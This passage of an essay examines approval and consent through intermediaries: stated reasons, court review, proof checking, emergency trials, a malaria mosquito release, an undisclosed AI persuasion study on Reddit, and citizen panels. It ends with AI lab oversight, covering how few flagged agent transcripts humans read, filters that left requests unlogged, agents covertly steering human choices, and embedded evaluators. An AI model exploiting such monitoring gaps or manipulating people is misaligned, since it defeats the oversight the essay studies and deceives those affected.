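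The difference between passing on a reason and passing on only an approval matters more when a report goes through several people. Suppose an engineer approves a change, her manager approves it because she did, and the board approves it because he did. The board has to trust both of them, much as the 67 medical schools did when they accepted another board's approval of a survey. If the board also receives the engineer's reason, it can ask an outsider to check that reason without trusting the manager at all. The board members don't need to understand the reason, but they do need to pass it on intact.

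Lumbroso would require anyone making an important decision to state what would have reversed it, in a form that someone else can test. An approval that reviewers would have given to any proposal is a rubber stamp. For example, an ethics committee could write that it would have refused the trial if more than one animal in twenty had developed liver damage, and a journalist could then ask to see the animal data.

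Lumbroso illustrates the lack of such reasons with sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a ticked box recommending some low-risk offenders for an alternative to prison. They did not have to explain why they followed or ignored it, provided the sentence stayed within the guidelines. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score, a gap no single case file could have revealed. Lumbroso concedes that requiring reasons might not have narrowed it, since people can write a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds.

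He proposes a two-step test to detect made-up reasons. Suppose an AI system recommends one way of keeping users signed in to a phone app, and records that it would have chosen another if cancelling a login had to take effect immediately. A reader who sees only this record predicts what the system would do if that requirement changed, and if only the app's colours changed. Someone then gives the same system the original task from scratch, once unchanged and once with each change, and compares the results with the predictions.

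If adding the requirement does not change the recommendation, the stated condition may have had no effect on it. If changing the colours does change the recommendation, the system may be responding to something missing from the record, or its answers may be unstable. Nobody can run this test on a human committee, because its members remember the case, so an AI system can be easier to examine than a person in this respect.

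Lumbroso has not yet run the test. Passing it would show that a record predicts what a system does, but the system could still be following a bad rule consistently. People and systems may also write useless conditions. When Lumbroso audited ten conditions from his own projects, all ten stated the consequences of a mistake and none stated what would reveal one.

### How courts examine experts

American courts have decades of experience in testing reasons they could not have produced themselves. A judge who cannot say how much soot in the air is safe may still have to review the agency that sets the limit. Their method is called hard look review, which Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes as a check on how an agency reasoned, not whether it was right. Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the court asks whether the agency considered the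 relevant factors and made no clear error of judgment. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) added that the agency must address important aspects of the problem and reasonable alternatives, and give adequate reasons when it changes course.

The *State Farm* case shows what this can achieve. The agency responsible for road safety had required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. It then withdrew the rule because carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court objected that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could see that an obvious option was missing without knowing how many lives airbags save. They also had help, because the insurance companies that brought the case had a strong incentive to point out the gap.

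Caputo describes the drawbacks of this kind of review at length. Agencies write for the judges who may later read the record, so their reasons become longer without becoming clearer. Changing one number in the American standard for fine soot took three years and a 200-page explanation. Groups with money and lawyers also get far more out of the process than the general public does. And an agency can consider everything it should and still be wrong.

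Hard look review does not protect the experts' independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A court can still examine the reasons an agency gives, but an official who fears dismissal may leave out the inconvenient ones.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests similar rules for AI systems that help make governance decisions. One is that an agency must defend its decision with the reasons it actually had, not better ones invented afterwards. This is hard to enforce on a language model, because its written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. A test like Lumbroso's would at least catch some of these omissions.

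### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to approve something one cannot understand, because each step of a proof either follows from earlier steps or does not, but human review once came to a halt even there.

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not certify it and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the argument in 2005 anyway.

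Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so he started a project called Flyspeck to rewrite the proof in a form that programs called proof assistants could check step by step. Every step has to pass through a small core in the program, often only a few hundred lines of code, that applies the rules of logic. His team finished in 2014, after finding and correcting errors in the original proof.

A reader who wants to rely on this proof has to trust the core, the computer it runs on and the definitions in the statement of the theorem, which many other people have reason to examine, but not Hales, the twelve referees or the three gigabytes. The core also checks how the parts fit together, so it leaves no gap like the one that destroyed the Mars orbiter. A mathematician who works on one chapter must state exactly what she takes from the other chapters, and the program rejects the proof if they don't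 supply it.

AI systems can now write proofs that software can check. In an early case from January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle settled a question about factorials that the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked decades earlier, producing a proof in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Nobody had to understand the proof to know that it was valid, but people did have to work out what Erdős had meant, because his wording, taken literally, allowed a trivial answer. Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but readers still have to check that the statement is the one people care about.

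That comparison is fairly easy for a question about factorials but harder for claims about the physical world. Hales's theorem is about perfect spheres of equal size, and real oranges are neither perfect nor equal. Engineers can prove that a control program never opens a valve while the pressure sensor reads above a certain limit, but not that the sensor works or that the limit is right. A proof can help a reviewer by reducing the remaining doubt to a short list of assumptions, but people have to check those assumptions by measuring things, and they may all miss the same error. No set of axioms implies that a mesh prevents hernias, so the surgeons in the stoma trial had to try it on patients.

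Questions of value are even harder. A computer could check that a lottery gives every patient the same chance of receiving a scarce drug, but not whether an equal chance is fair when some patients are much sicker than others. The calculation for combining reviewers does not apply either, because it requires every proposal to be either flawed or sound. Three doctors may disagree about whether the youngest patients should come first even if none of them has missed anything. If they agree, they may be right, or they may agree only because they are about the same age.

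## Authorizing for people who never chose the intermediary

The three doctors who disagree about whether the youngest patients should come first may reach a fair decision, but the patients never asked them to make it. Fred's companion could order fish for Fred because Fred had left the choice to him. If he also orders for the strangers at the next table, they owe him nothing, however good his taste. Consent by delegation fails for people who delegated nothing:

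1. A delegate gets his power to permit something from the person who appointed him.
2. That person can give away only her own rights.
3. So a delegate cannot waive the rights of anyone who did not appoint him.

However many people delegate a decision, they cannot consent for someone who has not. Suppose a town wants to spray against mosquitoes, and 9,999 of its 10,000 residents leave the decision to a health board. The board has their permission, but the spray will also drift into the last resident's garden. If the town needs her consent, she can stop the spraying by herself, and her neighbours will then have to live with mosquitoes that they did not choose either.

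### Authority without consent

Governments rely on public authority, the right to make decisions that bind people who have not agreed to them. A city, for example, chlorinates its water without asking each household. John Locke tried to base this right on consent, arguing that anyone who travels a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

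A better defence, which the philosophers Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano have developed in different ways, starts from disagreement. People who share a water supply need one decision about what goes into it, and they will disagree about what it should be. A procedure that gives each of them an equal say treats them as equals, including those who lose. The losers have not consented, but they have a reason to accept the result, because their say counted as much as anyone's and they can try to reverse the decision. That reason is weaker for people who have no vote, never hear about the decision or cannot undo its effects.

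Public authority also has limits. In 1905, the year of Anna Mohr's case, the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on Henning Jacobson, a pastor who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak in Massachusetts. The Court held that the state could limit his liberty to protect the public, and did not claim that he had consented. Jacobson paid the fine, but nobody vaccinated him by force.

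Having authority is different from being accepted as having it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is rightful. He points out that good performance does not produce this belief. Social media companies gave people new ways to speak, but their users still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. The belief matters because people cooperate more readily with authorities they consider rightful. It cannot be enough to give someone authority, though, because the men in the Tuskegee study mostly accepted the doctors' right to direct them.

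### Who may shape the offer

Research on whole populations seems a natural place for public authority, because it needs data from very many people and nobody can foresee every use. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, ask why participants should control how researchers seek their permission. Their targets are dynamic consent and a variant called meta-consent, in which each person chooses how often, and for what kinds of research, she wants to be asked. Their argument runs roughly like this:

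1. Broad consent respects a person's autonomy as well as specific consent does.
2. So autonomy does not require researchers to let each participant choose between them.
3. Who should design the choice depends on what the activity is for.
4. Research is for producing knowledge that helps future patients, which takes expertise and a stable group of participants.
5. So researchers and a governing body should design the offer, and each person should accept or refuse it.

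The third step compares research with activities that give people different amounts of control. An airline passenger decides whether to fly but cannot redirect the plane once it is taxiing. Someone who volunteers to work overseas accepts a programme that its organizers designed, because the people it helps depend on volunteers not changing their minds halfway. A customer in a sandwich shop picks her own fillings, since the shop exists to please her. Sheehan and colleagues think research is more like volunteering than like buying a sandwich.

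That seems right about the design of a study, but it is less convincing about questions such as whether a drug company may have the data, where a geneticist's training gives no special insight. Sheehan and colleagues do want patients and members of the public on the governing body, but they value evidence about participants' wishes mainly because it helps recruitment. On that view, a biobank that could recruit enough people anyway would have little reason to ask what participants want.

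The argument also assumes that everyone affected is asked and can refuse. The passenger chose the flight, but people who live under its path did not. In one passage Sheehan and colleagues go further and suggest that some uses of data may be valuable enough to outweigh the need for any consent, particularly where governance is good. They may be right, but someone with authority over the people affected still has to make that decision. Many countries have made it for cancer registries by passing laws that require doctors to report every case. A patient who objects can at least complain to the legislators who passed the law, but she has no comparable influence over a university's data committee.

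### Patients who cannot answer

Emergency medicine poses the problem one patient at a time. A woman who is bleeding to death after a car crash cannot consent to a trial, and her husband may be an hour away. If researchers could study only patients who consent, doctors would never learn which treatments work for people like her. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration adopted a rule, section 50.24 of its regulations, that allows such trials without consent under these conditions:

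1. An ethics committee finds that the patients' lives are in danger, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, that the patients themselves might benefit, and that researchers could not practicably run the trial with consent. A doctor who has no part in the trial must agree.
2. Before the trial starts, the researchers or the committee consult representatives of the communities where it will run.
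3. The sponsor tells the public about the plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand, and about the results afterwards.
4. An independent committee monitors the data while the trial is under way.
5. Researchers try to reach someone who can legally consent for the patient while the treatment can still work. If they cannot, they try to ask a relative whether he objects.

The patient or her family must be told about the trial as soon as possible, and may end her participation. If a committee refuses such a trial, the sponsor has to tell the agency and the other committees reviewing it. The agency considered requiring this for ordinary trials too, but dropped the idea.

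None of these safeguards amounts to her consent. People who attend the consultation can give opinions but have no vote. The rule's authority comes from the agency, which made it under powers from Congress after publishing a draft and taking comments. The requirement of a possible direct benefit to the patient limits that authority by stopping researchers from using an unconscious person purely for the sake of others.

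The PolyHeme trial tested that limit. From 2004 to 2006, Northfield Laboratories sponsored a trial of PolyHeme, its blood substitute made from human haemoglobin, in badly injured patients. Ambulances do not usually carry blood, so crews gave half the patients PolyHeme and the other half the usual salt solution. At the hospital, doctors gave the salt-solution patients donated blood but kept the others on PolyHeme for up to 12 hours, even though blood was available.

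The bioethicists Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected to the hospital stage in an open letter to ethics committees in 2006. The treatment available in the ambulance was clearly unsatisfactory, but the hospital had blood, which doctors had used for decades, so the critics thought the rule no longer covered patients there. Supporters of the trial replied that transfused blood has its own dangers, including damage to the immune system, and that the Food and Drug Administration had accepted the design. The critics seem to have the better argument, because few people who were bleeding heavily would turn down blood for an experimental substitute, even though blood may be imperfect.

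Hospitals held meetings and publicized the trial, and people who did not want to take part could wear a special bracelet. Anyone who wanted to refuse had to hear about the trial, decide before any accident, and wear the bracelet every day for more than two years. An independent monitoring committee reviewed the results as they came in and let the trial continue. When Ernest Moore and colleagues published the results in 2009, 13.4% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme had died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others. With 714 patients, that difference could be due to chance. The agency declined to approve the product, and Northfield closed that year.

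The objection to the hospital stage did not depend on these results, and a committee could have acted on it beforehand. The ambulance stage alone would have been much easier to defend.

Parker and colleagues point out that community consultation cannot ensure that each individual would accept enrolment. If one in ten of the PolyHeme patients would have refused, about 70 people entered the trial against their wishes, and no public meeting could have identified them. Canada also allows emergency research without prior consent, and researchers there later ask the patient or family for permission to continue. Parker and colleagues cite interviews in which only a minority of adults who had survived critical illness found this unacceptable. In a British survey, most parents of children who had survived or died from meningitis also accepted this approach, but parents who had received specialist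 maternity or newborn care showed little support for similar approaches to research on newborns.

Most evidence of this kind comes from imagined cases. Mehl, Morain and Sugarman (2025), in *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, reviewed 82 publications on trials that test treatments in ordinary care, where researchers often replace written consent with a notice or a chance to opt out. Of these publications, 45 used hypothetical scenarios and only seven were part of a trial in progress. Asking families after a real enrolment, as the Canadians do, therefore provides useful evidence. If many families refuse to continue, the hospital should reconsider whether to enrol the next patient.

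### A village and its mosquitoes

Unlike a patient who wears a bracelet to opt out of an emergency trial, a household cannot opt out of a mosquito release. Target Malaria, an international research consortium, hopes to reduce malaria with a gene drive, a genetic element that passes to more offspring than usual and so spreads through a wild population. It began working in Burkina Faso in 2012 and planned to start with modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive.

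Barbosa, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement and social acceptance in genome editing for human benefit*, explain why the project sought agreement from communities. World Health Organization guidance requires individual consent when researchers collect data from people, for example by taking blood. Male mosquitoes do not bite and are released in shared spaces, so on this view the villagers are not research subjects. The project therefore asked the village for permission to release the mosquitoes, and individuals for permission to catch mosquitoes in their homes.

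The first release, of about 6,400 sterile male mosquitoes, took place in the village of Bana in July 2019. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes how the village decided. Researchers spent years studying who held power there, including among women, young people and ethnic minorities. They drew up a list of people who could speak for the village, checked it with each group and presented it to a public meeting. After an ethics committee had reviewed the procedure, four representatives signed for everyone: the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council.

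Four months before the release, the project surveyed the village to see whether residents agreed with their representatives. Of the 148 people who answered, 143 (96%) accepted the research. The project's teaching had also reduced the share of respondents who thought male mosquitoes transmit malaria, from 78% in 2014 to 10% in 2019. But only 76 of 126 people (60%) could describe the release, including the fact that the males would have no offspring.

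These figures are good evidence that the village did not object, but weaker evidence that it agreed freely, because the project itself taught the villagers, ran the survey and wanted them to say yes. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that people may see a conflict of interest in this. They reply that the project has to do this work itself to build trust and remain accountable, and that an ethics committee supervises it. The project could still do the teaching and let an independent body run the survey.

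Moloo (2018) made a more basic objection to Target Malaria's statement that it could not get consent from every affected person. She argued that their consent is essential precisely because the technology is so far-reaching, and that the consent of a handful of residents is not enough. She is right that four signatures are not the consent of a whole village. But a rule that everyone must agree would also stop insecticide spraying and the draining of swamps, and people would die of malaria as a result. A village's agreement is better understood as a collective decision, which needs fair representation and a real power to refuse.

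Researchers can sometimes get closer to individual consent. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* describes trials in Cairns, Australia, that released mosquitoes carrying Wolbachia, a bacterium that makes them less able to spread dengue. After two years of community work, including telephone surveys of random samples, researchers sought consent from one member of each participating household. This works better for households that host the releases than for their neighbours, because the mosquitoes can fly onto neighbouring properties.

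The second release was in another village, Souroukoudingan. An internal audit in 2017 had found that people there understood the project less well than people in Bana did, though Pare Toe and colleagues report that later checks showed improvement. According to Target Malaria (2025), the national biosafety agency authorized the release on 11 July 2025, the environmental agency gave a favourable opinion four days later, and an ethics committee and the communities also agreed. On 11 August the project released about 16,000 male mosquitoes, modified so that almost all their offspring are male.

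A week later police raided the research institute. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, reports that they sealed its offices and laboratories and searched everyone there, and that the government then sent a team to spray the village with insecticide. On 22 August the ministry of research announced that it had ended the project. That ministry supervises the biosafety agency that had authorized the release six weeks earlier.

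The reasons are disputed. Seneweb (2025) reported that the ministry's announcement gave none. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (2026) relays a later account in which the authorities cited biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria accepted the decision and said in a statement of 28 August that national authorities define the scope of its work.

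The halt did not show that the earlier approvals were worthless. Each body could refuse, but none could commit the others, so the villagers could keep the mosquitoes out but could not insist on having them. That arrangement is sensible when an action affects people far beyond the village. The manner of the halt is harder to defend, because a ministry that overrules its own regulator should explain why, and citizens had no vote to hold the military government, which had taken power in a coup in 2022, to account. Still, stopping a release takes less authority than starting one, and this release was meant to gather knowledge and would not have reduced malaria.

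A real gene drive would be more serious, because it could spread into countries whose people neither the village nor the ministry represents. UA.News reports that nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, and that Target Malaria hopes to run field trials by 2030. About 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra in May 2026 to discuss regulation. Ifedayo Adetifa, former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants each country to assess the evidence itself and keep the final decision. But if one country approves a release that its neighbour rejects, the mosquitoes will cross the border anyway, so neighbouring governments would need to agree before the first release.

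### People who were not asked

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, without disclosing this. Some were written under invented identities, including a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent.

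The forum's volunteer moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their AI comments were several times as likely as people's comments to change the poster's mind. They defended the study as important and low-risk, said they had checked every comment for harm, and argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the result.

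The researchers also cited an ethics committee's approval, but the committee had given much less than the word suggests. In April 2024 it considered a project with several parts, including the Reddit study. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. The moderators said the researchers later switched to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

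Even full approval could not have replaced the users' permission. To go ahead without consent, the researchers would have needed a rule like the one for emergencies, issued by a body with authority over the users, and they had no such rule. They also had less excuse than emergency doctors, because their subjects were awake and able to answer. Other researchers test persuasion on volunteers who know they are in a study and agree that some details will stay hidden until the end.

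Permission from the moderators would have helped, as the chief's signature did in Bana, because moderators enforce rules that users know when they join. It would not have been enough to justify inventing a rape victim. Someone who discusses a rape with a stranger has agreed to argue with another person, and a volunteer moderator cannot consent on her behalf to being deceived about whether the stranger is a person.

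The researchers' best argument for not telling the users was that it would have ruined the experiment, but they could have told some of them. If they had picked thirty members of the forum at random, explained the whole plan in confidence and asked whether it was acceptable, the other members would have had people like themselves to speak for them, and the experiment would have lost only thirty subjects.

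### Citizens chosen by lot

Such a panel is a small example of a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot who study a question and then advise or decide. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed in 2012, in *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems*, that other citizens could use one as a trusted proxy. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. No citizen has time to study more than a few of the decisions that affect her.
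2. On the rest, she has to rely on someone else's judgment.
3. Politicians and lobbyists have interests of their own, and she often cannot tell how far these affect their advice.
4. Members of a mini-public are ordinary people with no election to win, who have spent time on the question.
5. So she can reasonably treat their conclusion as a guide to what she would have thought, and save her attention for other matters.

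They also thought mini-publics could guide officials on new questions where the public has no opinion yet, which would include most new technologies.

Their main example came from British Columbia. In 2004 the province's government set up a Citizens' Assembly of 160 people, mostly one man and one woman from each electoral district, to decide whether the province needed a new voting system. The members spent most of a year learning about electoral systems and holding public hearings, then voted 146 to 7 for a system in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. In a May 2005 referendum, the proposal won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had required 60% overall.

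Campaign surveys of voters by the political scientists Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues fit the idea of a trusted proxy. People who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. Even those who knew little about the proposed system were more likely to do so if they saw the assembly's members as ordinary people like themselves.

Surveys cannot show that trust in the assembly caused those votes. People who had heard of it may have paid more attention to politics, and many had their own reasons to dislike the old system, which had given one party 77 of the 79 seats in 2001 with under 58% of the vote. In a second referendum on the same proposal in 2009, only 39% supported it. By then the assembly had been gone for over four years, and both sides had public money for their campaigns. Voters may have forgotten why they trusted the assembly, or learned more about the proposed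 system and liked it less.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues, most fully in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), that citizens who accept a mini-public's conclusion because of who reached it are showing blind deference. Her objection goes like this:

1. A mini-public is useful because its members learn things and change their minds, so its conclusion will often differ from what the public thinks.
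2. Its members usually still disagree at the end, and an outsider cannot tell which side she would have joined.
3. She cannot hold the members to account or vote them out.
4. So if their conclusion becomes law on their say-so, she has to obey a rule that she may reject and cannot influence.

Lafont would keep mini-publics and have citizens use them to start arguments, expose neglected problems and challenge majorities, so that the rest of the public can make up its own mind.

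The second step is stronger when the members nearly agree. If the assembly had been a random sample, its vote of 146 to 7 would suggest that between 91% and 98% of voters would have supported the proposal after the same year of study. A voter with no reason to think herself unusual could then expect to agree. If it had split 85 to 75, the range would run from 45% to 61%, and she could infer almost nothing about her own view. Even the large majority should be read with some caution, because the members had volunteered after a random mailing and had learned from the same teachers, so they could share blind spots. A voter who knows that she is unusual, for example because she lives in a remote district that the new system would merge with several others, cannot treat their vote as a prediction of her own.

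A second reply is that voters need not defer blindly. A voter who doesn't understand electoral systems can still check how the organizers chose the members, who taught them and who paid. She can also read the members' reasons. Since 2010, small panels of Oregon voters have studied several ballot measures, and the state has printed their findings, with arguments on both sides, in the official pamphlet it sends to voters. A reader who finds the arguments unconvincing can ignore the panel.

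Defenders of mini-publics also point out that most voters already rely on parties and newspapers. Lafont can answer that voters choose their party and can abandon it. Some theorists, such as Hélène Landemore, reply that selection by lot is fair because everyone has the same chance to serve. This argument is more persuasive for a parliament that constantly draws new members than for a single assembly like British Columbia's, in which a resident had about one chance in 18,000 of a seat.

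Lafont's objection is strong against a mini-public whose decision binds everyone, but much weaker against one that advises before a public vote or an accountable decision. In British Columbia, each voter could choose whether to trust the assembly, and if the proposal had passed, its authority would have come from the referendum. A losing voter would have lived under a system that some of her neighbours supported because they trusted the assembly, but she would have had the same vote as they did and could have campaigned to change it back.

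Used in this way, panels chosen by lot could improve several of the other arrangements. A public meeting about an emergency trial attracts people with free evenings and strong opinions. Thirty randomly chosen residents, paid for their time, would be more like the patients whom ambulances bring in. They might well have asked why patients in the trial should go without blood in a hospital that had it. For a gene drive, a panel could include people from every country the mosquitoes might reach. Its advice would still have to go to governments, and people in a country without elections could do little if their government ignored it.

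## Applying the steps to an AI action

A panel of residents can spend several weekends on one release of mosquitoes, but software agents act far too often for a panel to consider each action that way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The paper is by members of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive the people who run them.

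People at AI companies still make the biggest decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. But most of what the agents do each day is read only by another program.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts, or records of what an agent did, as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues, who took these figures from Anthropic's publications, add that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. The agents must therefore produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people read about one in every one to two million.

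These numbers understate how often humans check, because they cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and count only dedicated safety reviews. Engineers also check the code their agents write, and The Decoder reports that this checking has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding agent transcripts went on to further review.

Suppose ten of the 100,000 flagged transcripts are serious, and people pick their 50 at random. Each pick has a 99.99% chance of being harmless, so the chance that all 50 are harmless is 0.9999^50, or 99.5%. People therefore have a 0.5% chance of reading even one serious transcript, and would find one about every four years.

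According to the security blog rud.is (2026), a second program filters out false alarms and passes about 50 transcripts to researchers, so the 50 are not a random sample. If the filter is good, all ten serious cases may reach the researchers. If it mistakes one kind of sabotage for ordinary work, no case of that kind will reach them, and their judgment of the other transcripts cannot make up for that.

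Hiring more readers would help. A large company could afford the 420 or so full-time readers needed to read all 100,000 transcripts at ten minutes each, although some transcripts would take much longer to follow. Reading a random sample of the discarded flags is cheaper, but the company would learn little about rare cases. If people read 300 and found nothing serious, up to 1% of the rest could still be serious, which is about 1,000 a week.

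Planting flaws works better here too. A company could slip 60 transcripts of known sabotage into a week's traffic and count how many reach the human readers and how many of those they recognize. Pistillo and colleagues propose this, and point out that American airport security already projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a similar test of the people behind those monitors. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not tested its human review step extensively. Apollo would probably gain work if governments required such tests, but the lack of published tests is a real gap regardless.

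The number of flags also matters in an emergency. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, readers working at the usual pace would need almost two years to read them. They could presumably speed up, but an agent keeps working while its record is unread. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

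Some activity never reaches the monitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking dangerous biological requests. The setting also stopped the system from recording the requests the filters flagged, so reviewers working from those records would have missed them, however many reviewers there were. Anthropic later had one of its models search the original chats, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

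Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its cybersecurity tests, in which some Claude models attacked real companies. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complained that the earliest incident the company had reported, from April 2026, went undetected for about three months, and that the company started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a failure of its own. Anthropic then found an earlier incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

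AI agents may influence even the decisions that people keep. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with those agents chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents changed fewer than 86% of the choices. An executive who approves a release after reading an agent's summary is in much the same position as those people. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the ones that executives review as well, and publishing the share that executives reject.

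### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

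METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report, needs Anthropic's approval before publishing.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). American national banks pay fees that fund their supervisors, so payment by the examined company need not compromise an examiner's independence. But the comparison fails in other respects, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to stop what it is doing. Anthropic chose METR, which can criticize a release but cannot prevent it.

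METR's dependence on AI companies' goodwill is a bigger worry than its finances. METR discloses on its website that AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they sell model use. An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation to do its work has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it receives no money from it.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. He is probably right about a full audit, but if the six choose for themselves which 50 transcripts to read, they could learn something that a larger team reading transcripts the company selected would not.

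OpenAI followed in November 2026 with four outside groups. They are Apollo, METR, Transluce, a nonprofit research group, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work.
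- OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
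- Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The criticism seems fair, since an employee can ordinarily talk to any colleague.

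Publication rights do not guarantee that readers can check much. Pistillo and colleagues call METR's November 2026 study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic the most extensive independent assessment so far. But the published version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power the company devotes to safety was dropped midway through the study. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the broader complaint that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

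### Auditors and public powers

Governments have so far added mostly promises. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI now cite their embedded evaluators as part of how they keep that pledge. California enacted a law that month to establish independent verification organizations, and a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would do something similar nationally. The first things to find out about any such body are whether the developer picks its own verifier and whether it can go to another if the first refuses.

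Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, order an evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out. Ultimately, it can restrict a model or take it off the European market. A company can release a model without the Commission's permission, so the Commission acts more like a food inspector than a drug regulator.

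| Evaluators | Who chooses them | What they can do about a bad model |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Publish, with narrow removals |
| Four groups at OpenAI | OpenAI | Publish conclusions, with limits on the evidence |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Nothing that binds the company |
| Experts working for the European Commission | The Commission | Advise the Commission, which can restrict or withdraw the model |

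In the first three rows, the evaluators advise the company, which can release the model against their advice. They may also inform the public, which is valuable, but nobody affected by the model appointed them.

All these evaluators examine an AI company or its models. A city that wants to put a model in charge of something needs its own review.

### A program that wants to run the water

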